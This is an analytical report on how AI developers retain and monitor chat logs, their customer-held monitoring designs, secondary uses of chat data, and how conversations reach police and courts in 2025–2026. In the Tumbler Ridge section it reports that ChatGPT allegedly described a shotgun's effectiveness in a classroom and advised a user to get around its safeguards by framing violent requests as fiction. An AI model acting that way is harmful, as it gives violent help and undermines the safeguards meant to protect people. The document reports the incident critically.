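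A difference in the deletion rules matters more. In June and still in late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page, which lists the models the policy applies to, allowed longer retention for data "subject to a safety investigation" or a legal duty. But in the July and October versions of the retention page, the exception covered anything the automated systems had flagged. An investigation suggests that a person has taken an interest in an exchange, whereas a program can flag one in a fraction of a second. If the safeguards deliberately err towards catching harmless requests, the choice between these rules could affect many innocent customers. Anthropic described the exceptions as rare but gave no figures on either page.

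### The partial return of zero data retention

The rule conflicted with the way many businesses handle confidential information. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, health providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. Hospitals and law firms often have obligations to their patients or clients that they cannot meet by relying on a supplier's good intentions.

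On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's data retention rule. A day later Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the required data themselves. Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026) pointed out that this would move the mandatory copy without removing it.

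At the end of August, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced this plan under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic had designed the system with more than 100 customers, so the work must have started before OpenAI's preview, though competition may have led Anthropic to announce it sooner. Until the system was ready, eligible businesses could use the Fable models with zero data retention.

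In late November the exemption covered only a business's own internal applications and certain products built on Claude, and it excluded the Mythos models. Anthropic reserved the right to change or withdraw it, and its classifiers still checked each request as it arrived. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The 30-day rule remained the default for other business customers.

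The episode shows that a developer can be right that safety requires keeping data and still be able to keep it less intrusively. After customers with large budgets refused the original arrangement, Anthropic still held that it needed to compare requests over time, but it found another place to store them.

### How customer-held monitoring works

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a division of labour between the two companies:

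1. The customer stores its activity data in its own cloud account and can encrypt the data with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, comparing requests across sessions and accounts.
3. The systems look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords.
4. Alerts go to the customer, whose own staff read the flagged exchanges and decide what to do.

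The storage, the keys and the fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that wants to keep Anthropic's staff from reading anything has to choose the automated review as well as the storage.

A bank's own reviewers may judge an alert better than Anthropic's would, because they know what the employee was working on and already have permission to see the bank's secrets. The design is weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, since an alert sent to a criminal's front company, for example, would only warn the criminals. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which businesses are eligible, and it can still enforce its rules, but the announcement does not specify how much its staff learn when an alert goes to a customer.

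OpenAI's system gives the developer a little more information. Content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated checks look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI might learn, for example, that an account had produced a severe cyberattack alert, without seeing the prompts. It can restrict the account based on the alert, and a customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the text in an appeal. OpenAI therefore depends less on the customer's honesty, but it may have to act on a classifier's output that its staff cannot check.

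By November OpenAI's documentation listed two further arrangements that it could impose on customers who otherwise qualified for zero data retention.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | The customer's staff |
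| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers |

OpenAI may use Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and must first notify the customer in writing. OpenAI therefore kept the power to suspend zero data retention for particular customers and models, although it had presented its system as a way to preserve zero data retention.

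It is unclear how much of the content stored under Private Retention OpenAI can read. In August OpenAI described a planned option in which it would store content but have no copy of the customer's keys, so its staff could not read anything. The November documentation excludes Private Retention content from human review "unless required by applicable law", an exception that would be unnecessary if OpenAI could never decrypt the text. The exception may refer only to suspected child abuse images, which OpenAI keeps for review and reporting under all these arrangements, or OpenAI may be able to read more than the August description suggested.

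Encryption alone cannot solve the problem, because a classifier normally has to read the text to judge it. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Together they could show a customer that only the agreed classifier had read the text, which is better evidence than a written policy. But they cannot show that the classifier looks only for dangerous things, and a software update could widen what it looks for. Tetali lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

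If the customer holds the only copy, the developer cannot later search it for a new purpose, and police would normally have to go to the customer for it. But an employer that stores a month of its workers' prompts could still read them to judge performance or find out who was looking for another job. Anthropic's announcement compares the monitoring to the checks companies already make for "insider risk", and none of the controls it describes stops an employer from using the data in other ways.

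Consumers cannot buy any of these protections. The Next Web notes that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's personal plans and that Private Safety Processing does not change this. A bank could make Anthropic redesign its storage because Anthropic wanted its business. A single subscriber who cancels has far less influence, although a personal conversation may well be more sensitive than a bank's code.

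### Other uses inside the companies

Developers use conversations for more than catching misuse. Depending on the use, the conversations come from safety logs, from ordinary product data (the conversations a service keeps so it can work), or from a store that combines the two.

| Use | Documented example | Data used |
|---|---|---|
| Training safety classifiers | Anthropic | Shared store: flagged chats, feedback and chats from users who allow training |
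| Training general models | Anthropic | The same shared store |
| Research on how people use AI | Anthropic's Clio | Mostly product data |
| Advertising | ChatGPT | Product data |
| Detecting competitors that copy a model | Anthropic | Account metadata and patterns of requests, as in safety logs |

Training a classifier on flagged conversations is the use closest to the original purpose. A classifier learns to recognise scams from real examples, and correcting its mistakes in training helps it avoid flagging novelists. When Anthropic asked consumers for their data in 2025, it promised better detection, fewer false alarms, and better coding and reasoning in future models. One setting covered all of these uses, so users could not agree to help with safety while refusing to help improve the product.

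Anthropic can train on conversations flagged by its safety systems even if the user has refused training. Its privacy policy on model training, current in November 2026, lists conversations flagged for breaking its rules as a source of training data, alongside those from people who gave permission or sent feedback. The policy describes the resulting systems as general-purpose models and states that the same material may be used in several stages of training. Flagged conversations can therefore be used to train Anthropic's main products.

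This is the clearest documented case of safety data serving another purpose inside a developer, but the policy describes what Anthropic may do, not how often it does it. Much of the use may still be for safety, since trainers need examples of requests for help with a poison to teach a model to refuse them. But the policy does not limit flagged conversations to that kind of training, and Anthropic can keep training data for as long as it needs them for future models.

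Business data has stronger protection. Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and in June it promised not to train new Claude models on the data it keeps under the 30-day rule. The promise would still allow it to train a separate safety classifier on that data, and deleting the logs on the thirtieth day would not remove what the classifier had already learned. OpenAI also excludes API data from training by default, while it tells consumers that they can opt out.

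Research on how people use AI began mainly with product data. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for analysing large numbers of conversations without analysts reading them. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details, software groups similar summaries, and Claude then describes each group. Analysts see descriptions only for groups above a minimum size. Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations from personal accounts. It later used the same approach in its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025 and covers which work tasks people give to Claude.

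Anthropic's safety staff also used Clio to help find groups of accounts producing spam, and they ran it on some business traffic for safety investigations. A research tool for product data thus became useful for detecting misuse, whereas critics of safety logs usually fear the reverse. A company might find it hard to separate research from safety investigations, since the same analysis of the same conversations can serve both.

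Some contracts do not separate safety monitoring from other uses of data. OpenAI's (2024) data processing agreement for business customers listed "insights, reporting, analytics" together with abuse and safety monitoring as parts of one purpose, providing and supporting its services. Under that wording, moving data from abuse monitoring to analytics for the service would not count as a change of purpose. The appeals court in *Lambus* took a similarly broad view of parole supervision.

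The boundary between safety logs and advertising has been clearer so far. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matches advertisements to the topic of a conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, to earlier chats, but does not show the chats to advertisers. This is a secondary use of product data rather than safety logs. Anthropic's training policy rules out using personal data in its training material to market to the people the data is about.

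Detecting copied models is harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's model, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It identified them from internet addresses, other metadata and patterns of requests across accounts, much as it would look for a coordinated cyberattack.

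Anthropic presented the copying as a safety problem because a copied model might have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from reproducing its product cheaply. In June it promised not to use retained business data for any "non-safety-related purpose." That promise could therefore still allow Anthropic to search the data for competitors, and Anthropic would decide whether the search counted as safety.

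## AI conversation logs reach police and courts, 2025 to 2026

A court can order a developer to produce chats for reasons unrelated to safety, even if the developer has made promises about how it will use its data. By 2026, AI chats were reaching police and courts by four routes.

| Route | Who starts it | Main case | Did safety monitoring pick out the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal demand about a known suspect | Investigators | Palisades fire | No sign of it |
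| Reverse search | Investigators | ChatGPT warrant of September 2025 | No sign of it |
| Civil litigation | The other side in a lawsuit | *New York Times v. OpenAI* | No |
| Police referral | The developer | Tumbler Ridge | Yes, but OpenAI did not tell the police before the attack |

The Tumbler Ridge case is the only one in which a safety system flagged the user. The other cases seem to have involved ordinary chat history, so a law that protected only safety logs might not have affected them.

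### The Palisades fire

The Palisades fire killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025 and destroyed more than 6,000 homes. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of lighting a smaller fire early on New Year's Day that smouldered underground for a week until strong winds revived it. Investigators found him through location data before they read his chats. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*, reports that phone company records showed more than 1,000 phones in the area, but only Rinderknecht's stood out near where the fire began. Agents then obtained more than 40 search warrants for his home, car and digital records.

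At least some of the chats came from Rinderknecht's phone. On his way down the hill, he made a three-minute screen recording of himself calling 911 and asking ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. A federal agent argued in the *Criminal Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) that Rinderknecht made the recording to create evidence of an innocent explanation. The agent also quoted a prompt about burning a Bible and another asking for a painting of a burning forest, but didn't explain how investigators had obtained them. Clough (2026) reports in *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* that a judge refused to exclude the evidence from the warrants, including ChatGPT images of a burning city on Rinderknecht's phone.

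Agents seized Rinderknecht's devices in January 2025, but the lead investigator testified about prompts from that summer, which must have come from a later device or his online account. It is unclear whether OpenAI supplied any of them.

Police often don't need the developer's help to obtain AI conversations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave officers the passcode to a phone, where they found conversations with ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. A rule limiting how a developer may use its logs would not cover the copy on a user's phone.

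Prosecutors used the chats to argue that Rinderknecht wanted revenge on society. The lead investigator, who had read more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT, told the jury that Rinderknecht used it as a "diary". He had asked it why he was always angry and written about his loneliness. Judge Anne Hwang told jurors that the chats could show his motive, state of mind or intent but were not evidence that he had lit the fire. This modest use restriction relied on jurors to separate why he might have lit the fire from whether he did, after they had heard days of testimony about his private thoughts.

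The first trial ended in June 2026 without a verdict, with ten jurors favouring acquittal (Associated Press, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*, 2026). A second jury convicted the defendant of arson in November (Associated Press, *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson*, 2026). Neither outcome shows how much the chats mattered to the jurors.

The case also shows a drawback of deleting data. When the investigation began, Verizon no longer had its location records for the night of the fire, so the defence could argue that other people might have been nearby. Nobody can now know whether those records would have helped Rinderknecht or the prosecution.

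### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main federal law that applies when police seek data from the company instead of from the phone. Congress worried that the Constitution might not protect messages held by a computer operator, so it restricted when providers could disclose them. The act covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

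| What police want from the provider | What they generally need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, connection times and internet addresses | A subpoena, which does not require a judge's approval |
| Other account records | A court order based on specific facts |
| The content of messages | A warrant |
| Any of these in an emergency | The provider's agreement |

The text of the act allows police to get some older messages without a warrant. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of e-mail, and technology companies have generally insisted on one since. OpenAI (2026) requires American police to get a warrant for content and at least a subpoena for anything else. The policy of xAI, the developer of Grok, is less clear because it accepts "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court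 order, or warrant".

OpenAI also agrees to preserve a user's data for 90 days at the request of police, and for another 90 if they ask again. A 30-day deletion rule therefore doesn't protect a user if police make the request before the data is deleted. The company promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice could endanger someone.

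The act allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose content if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A separate federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports on to the police.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the act applies to chatbot conversations, even though Congress wrote it long before chatbots existed and only one person takes part. Courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years, and have treated search queries as content. She concludes that prompts and the model's answers are content too. In at least one warrant application, a federal agent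 cited the act as the authority for demanding ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from an e-mail case.

Her reading is persuasive, but it leaves unclear which parts of a safety log count as content. The act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A reviewer's summary of a chat seems to fit that definition, while the time of a login does not. A classifier score such as "planning a theft: 0.71" falls somewhere in between, because it reveals what the chat was probably about. If courts decided that the act did not cover chatbots, it would no longer stop a developer from volunteering whole conversations to the police when there was no emergency.

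Governments made few requests for user data at first. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. That was the latest count available in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. In March 2026 Pfefferkorn still described the number of requests as "shockingly minuscule", but she expected it to rise as investigators learned what the company could provide. Such counts leave out chats that police find on phones and cases that a developer reports on its own initiative.

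### A warrant for the wording of a prompt

The application Pfefferkorn examined was for a reverse search. Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several websites that shared child sexual abuse material. They knew only an online username, but the administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and passed on some of the prompts and answers. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

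The prompts had nothing to do with the crimes, but they were unusual enough that they could help identify the user. In September 2025 investigators obtained a warrant that described the unknown user by the wording of the prompts, ChatGPT's answers and the approximate date of the Sherlock Holmes conversation. It ordered OpenAI to provide the user's name, login details, session history and internet addresses, among other information. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. The government arrested a suspect, but the arrest does not prove that the spreadsheet identified him.

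Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. Two people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but they would be very unlikely to receive the same long answers. A warrant for everyone who had asked about the address of a house that was set on fire would be much broader, because the results might include party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza delivery worker as well as the arsonist.

OpenAI's policy requires a government request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which would rule out the broader search if strictly enforced. But the company could probably run one technically, since finding a single account by its prompts means searching many accounts. To make such searches impossible, as Google did with location data, OpenAI would have to give up its own ability to search chats, which it needs to investigate misuse.

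### Whether *Chatrie* protects chats

In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that no federal court appeared to have decided whether people can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories. The Supreme Court later held in *Chatrie* that police had conducted a search when they obtained two hours of phone location data from Google.

Much of Justice Kagan's reasoning applies well to chatbot conversations. She gives a visit to a psychiatrist as an example of a revealing trip, and a person may tell a chatbot what they would have told the psychiatrist. Her refusal to exempt short periods also makes sense for text, because a single prompt can disclose an illness or a crime. Justice Gorsuch's property theory would be easier to apply to these conversations than to ankle monitors, since ChatGPT users can view and delete their chats.

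*Chatrie* probably extends to the text of chats, but it is less certain to cover account details or a developer's own classifier scores. Courts protect the contents of letters and e-mails even though another company carries them. A private chat resembles a letter more than it resembles the bank records and dialled numbers in the 1970s cases, which businesses needed for their own transactions. The best argument against extending the ruling is that people type prompts deliberately, whereas a phone records its location while its owner is doing something else. In *Carpenter*, the court also stressed that carrying a phone is indispensable to modern life, and using ChatGPT is still more of a choice. But letters and e-mails are protected even though people choose to write them.

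Safety monitoring could weaken users' claim to privacy. In *Warshak*, the appeals court suggested that customers might lose their expectation of privacy if an e-mail provider announced that it would audit and monitor their messages, and AI developers announce something similar. *Chatrie* makes this argument less convincing, because Google's warning that it might share locations with law enforcement did not persuade the majority. Still, a court could distinguish a company that might answer a warrant from one that scans every message for threats.

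Even a broad reading of *Chatrie* would leave two gaps. First, the Supreme Court did not decide what makes a reverse warrant valid. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had ruled that a geofence warrant was a forbidden general warrant, one that gives officials too much freedom to search. The Sherlock Holmes warrant would probably withstand that objection better than a search for a common question. Second, the ruling would not cover police referrals, which involve no warrant.

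### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

Civil litigants can obtain chats without suspecting any of the users of wrongdoing. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence that it reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this would force it to break its privacy promises, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

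OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold the ones it had already preserved. For more than four months before then, the company could not lawfully keep its promise to erase chats when users pressed "delete". Customers with zero data retention were not affected, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI believed that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and it wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, and that the sample's size, the removal of identifying details and a protective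 order reduced the risk to them.

The publishers had a reasonable need for the full sample, since conversations without copied text could help show how often copying happened. But some chats can still identify people after names and account numbers are removed, because someone who asks for help with a letter to a landlord may include an address and an account of a divorce. Stein's point about voluntary sharing resembles the third-party argument that the Supreme Court rejected for phone locations six months later in *Chatrie*, although that decision limits police searches and does not govern evidence in private lawsuits.

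### Chatbots and legal privilege

People also ask chatbots for legal help, and judges have disagreed about whether the other side can see the results. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, a financial executive facing fraud charges used Claude to prepare documents about his possible defence, which he later sent to his lawyers. Federal agents seized the documents in a search of his home, so the prosecution did not need Anthropic's logs.

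Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose user data to others, including government authorities. He rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because the documents did not come from the lawyers or reflect their strategy at the time.

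A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The plaintiff, who was representing herself, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge treated her ChatGPT material as protected work product. Typing it into a chatbot did not give up the protection, the judge held, because ChatGPT was a tool and she had not disclosed anything to her opponent.

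The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Attorney-client privilege requires confidential communication with a lawyer, while work-product protection can cover what people prepare for their own lawsuits and usually survives disclosure to someone other than an opponent. But Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy could cause problems well beyond Heppner's case, because nearly every online service reserves the right to answer lawful government demands, and lawyers routinely keep confidential files with such services.

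### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to report

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public complained that OpenAI had kept safety data from the police. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026, including five students at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

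OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February to explain why the company had banned the account in June 2025 without telling the police. Human reviewers had considered a referral but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for making one.

The ban did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. After the police released Van Rootselaar's name, OpenAI found a second account that its system for detecting banned users had missed, and gave it to the police. Banning someone without referring the case to the police can therefore leave the company knowing less about a possible danger than it did before the ban.

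O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. OpenAI might now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if there was still a potential risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so the company may have loosened them before the shooting. If it did, reviewing old bans under the new criteria might have led it to contact the police in time.

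Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have had up to eight months to act, but they would have needed lawful grounds to act on the violent messages, which OpenAI's reviewers had not considered an imminent plan. The Canadian government nevertheless regarded the decision not to report as a failure and threatened to regulate chatbots, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

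The argument for a lower threshold is that OpenAI already had the information, and its human reviewers had taken it seriously enough to ban the user. A teacher or doctor who had seen the same messages might have called someone. But OpenAI has to apply its threshold to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom its reviewers know only through text.

Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and one in a million is planning serious violence. Suppose also that an automated system correctly flags 90 percent of those 800 people and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users.

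| | People planning violence | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | About 800 million |
| Flagged by the system | 720 | About 80,000 |
| Still suspected after human review | 576 | About 800 |

In the last row's scenario, reviewers clear 99 percent of the innocent people but also dismiss a fifth of the dangerous ones. Even then, most referrals would concern people who were not planning violence. Some would be novelists, and others might be people in distress for whom a visit from armed police could be dangerous. A lower threshold would catch some of the 144 people the reviewers missed, but would also produce more mistaken reports. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real error rates needed to judge this tradeoff.

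The looser criteria may also fit the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception less well than the old requirement of credible and imminent planning, which closely matched it. A "potential risk" with no known target or date is harder to describe as an emergency that requires disclosure without delay, although the good-faith standard gives a provider considerable discretion.

Companies now have a strong incentive to report more users to the police. *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Strickland, 2026) reported in July that British Columbia was planning to sue OpenAI for failing to notify the police. A lawsuit in California also alleges that OpenAI should have alerted law enforcement to warning signs in a user's chats, according to NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026). If the police question a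 user because of a mistaken report, that user is much less likely to sue, and would have to overcome the company's claim that it acted in good faith.

The complaint widened in September, when the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), a Canadian Press article. If this is accurate, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by making ChatGPT refuse, without sending anything to the police. The chats would then be evidence about the company's conduct as well as the user's, so a law that kept all such records out of court could protect the developer.

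### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026) in the House of Commons on 10 June. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on large social media and chatbot services. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed it but thought it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She later also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thought these changes were unnecessary because existing offences and the bill's new duties would give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

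Section 17 of the bill requires the commission to publish guidelines on when a service "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police. The bill does not directly order companies to report users. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The danger would not have to be imminent, so the guidelines could recommend more referrals than OpenAI's old threshold did. The commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression when writing the guidelines.

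*Bill C-34*, a guide by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, explains that companies would also have to describe any procedure they have for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they use it. The disclosed figures would help fill the gap left by counts of government requests. Companies that breach the bill's duties could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and higher criminal fines for the most serious offences (DLA Piper, 2026).

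Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which campaigns against Bill C-34, argues that the bill's vague duties and large penalties would push companies to send false positives to the police. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, he adds that police might receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The concern is plausible even though the guidelines are not orders, because a company that ignored them would look bad after another attack.

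Neilson is less convincing on section 51. It would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause serious harm, and to direct the user to a service where they can talk to a person. It would not require the company to send the conversation anywhere, although Neilson reads it as requiring companies to refer such conversations to crisis services, perhaps including the police. He is right that the software would have to check every message for these signs, but it could do so while answering, without storing the text or showing it to an employee.

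Section 11 of the bill exempts private messaging features on social media from the bill's duties, but not private conversations with a chatbot. Section 12 says the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. That may do little to reassure chatbot users, since section 51 would still require software to recognise what they intend to do.

Bill C-34 was still before a House of Commons committee on 5 December 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of public testimony remained and the committee would consider amendments in the new year. Most of the committee's debate concerned age limits and online hate. Section 17 covers when a company should contact the police, what it should send and how, but it does not limit what the police may later do with the chats.

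## What the law in force in 2026 forbids AI developers to do with safety data

Canada's bill mostly concerns how a company should respond to a dangerous user. Laws in the United States and Europe already limit what companies may do with the data afterwards. American federal law mainly holds a developer to what it told its users, while European law also requires any new use to fit the purpose the developer collected the data for.

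### Promises to users and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A company deceives people if it misleads reasonable consumers about something material, meaning that it affects their choices.

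The closest precedent for safety logs is a 2022 case against Twitter. Between 2014 and 2019, more than 140 million users gave Twitter a phone number or e-mail address after it said this would help secure their accounts. According to the FTC, Twitter then let advertisers match those details with data the advertisers already had, to target particular people. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and to stop profiting from the data. Its offence was failing to mention the advertising, and the same use might well have been lawful if Twitter had clearly disclosed it when asking for the details.

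Twitter had to pay because it had also broken a 2011 order about its privacy practices. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, so a developer with no earlier order against it would risk years of supervision but not an immediate fine.

Anthropic's promise to use its 30-day business logs only for safety would be enforceable in the same way. The FTC would have a strong case if Anthropic used those logs to sell advertising, but a weaker one if it searched them for evidence of competitors copying Claude, because Anthropic calls that copying a safety problem.

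A developer can also change its promises, but FTC staff warned AI companies in February 2024 that loosening privacy terms through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment", for instance to start training on customers' data, may be unfair or deceptive. They cited an action from about 2004 against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics, which had rewritten its policy so it could share customers' data. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that the commission later removed at least three AI posts written under its previous chair, but the 2024 warning was still on its site in May 2026.

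The warning concerns data that a company already holds. A developer is much safer if it announces new terms and applies them only to later conversations. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, the old promise will cover almost no data a month after the change. The promise matters more for records kept longer, such as the classifier scores that Anthropic can keep for seven years.

The FTC has enforced promises about deletion too. Amazon told users of its Alexa voice assistant that they could delete their recordings at any time. According to the FTC, Amazon deleted files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere in a form it could use to develop products. For at least a year, it also gave 30,000 employees access to the recordings, though many didn't need it. Amazon settled in 2023 for $25 million, a penalty the FTC could seek because the case also involved a children's privacy law. The settlement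 barred Amazon from using voice data to create or improve any data product after a customer asked for its deletion.

AI developers also often hold several copies of a conversation. A developer that keeps a flagged copy for two years after the user deletes the chat is unlikely to violate section 5 if it has clearly disclosed that it does this. The Alexa case suggests that the developer would face legal trouble if it told the user that everything was deleted and then trained a product on the flagged copy.

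### The current commission

The FTC's present leadership still brings cases of this kind but is more sceptical about how much privacy promises matter. Mufarrige (2026), who directs the commission's consumer protection bureau but was giving his own views, argued in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that people often choose products for their price or function, so statements about privacy may be less likely to be material. The banks and law firms that refused Anthropic's 30-day rule could easily show that retention terms affected their choices, but a ChatGPT user who never read the terms might find it harder.

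Later that month, the commission accused the dating service OkCupid of breaking its privacy policy. According to the FTC complaint, OkCupid's operator gave users' photos, demographic details and locations to a company working on facial recognition because the operator's founders had personally invested in that company. OkCupid and an affiliate agreed to a settlement without admitting the allegations. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes an order imposing ten years of compliance duties. Announcing the case, Mufarrige said the FTC "enforces the privacy promises that companies make", according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

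The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called section 5 "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy and urged Congress to keep working on a national privacy law, according to Kelley Drye (2026).

The FTC has set a much stricter limit for safety data collected to check a user's age. Online services generally need a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. In February 2026, the commission announced that it would not enforce this requirement against general-audience services that collect data solely for age checks. The conditions include not using or disclosing the data for any other purpose, deleting them once the check is finished, and obtaining written assurances from any contractor that handles them (Mayer Brown, 2026).

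A chatbot company relying on this policy could not use a scan of someone's passport for advertising or model training. The policy is in effect a conditional use restriction, because a company that breaks the conditions loses protection from enforcement. But it covers only the age check, not the conversations that follow, and a later commission could withdraw it without an act of Congress.

### State privacy laws and security exemptions

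California's privacy law is closer to the European approach. A business may use personal data for the purpose it collected them for, or for another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. Any other use requires consent. The state's privacy regulator explains the test in regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 (CPPA, 2026).

Under these regulations, the business must consider what the person would reasonably have expected when it collected the data, based on factors such as their relationship with the business, the kind of data and how clearly the business explained its purpose. It must then consider how strong the link is between those expectations and the new use. In one example, which closely resembles the Twitter case, someone who gives a phone number to verify their identity at login expects the business to use it for that and not for marketing. In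 another, the regulator finds only a weak link between providing cloud storage and developing an unrelated facial recognition service.

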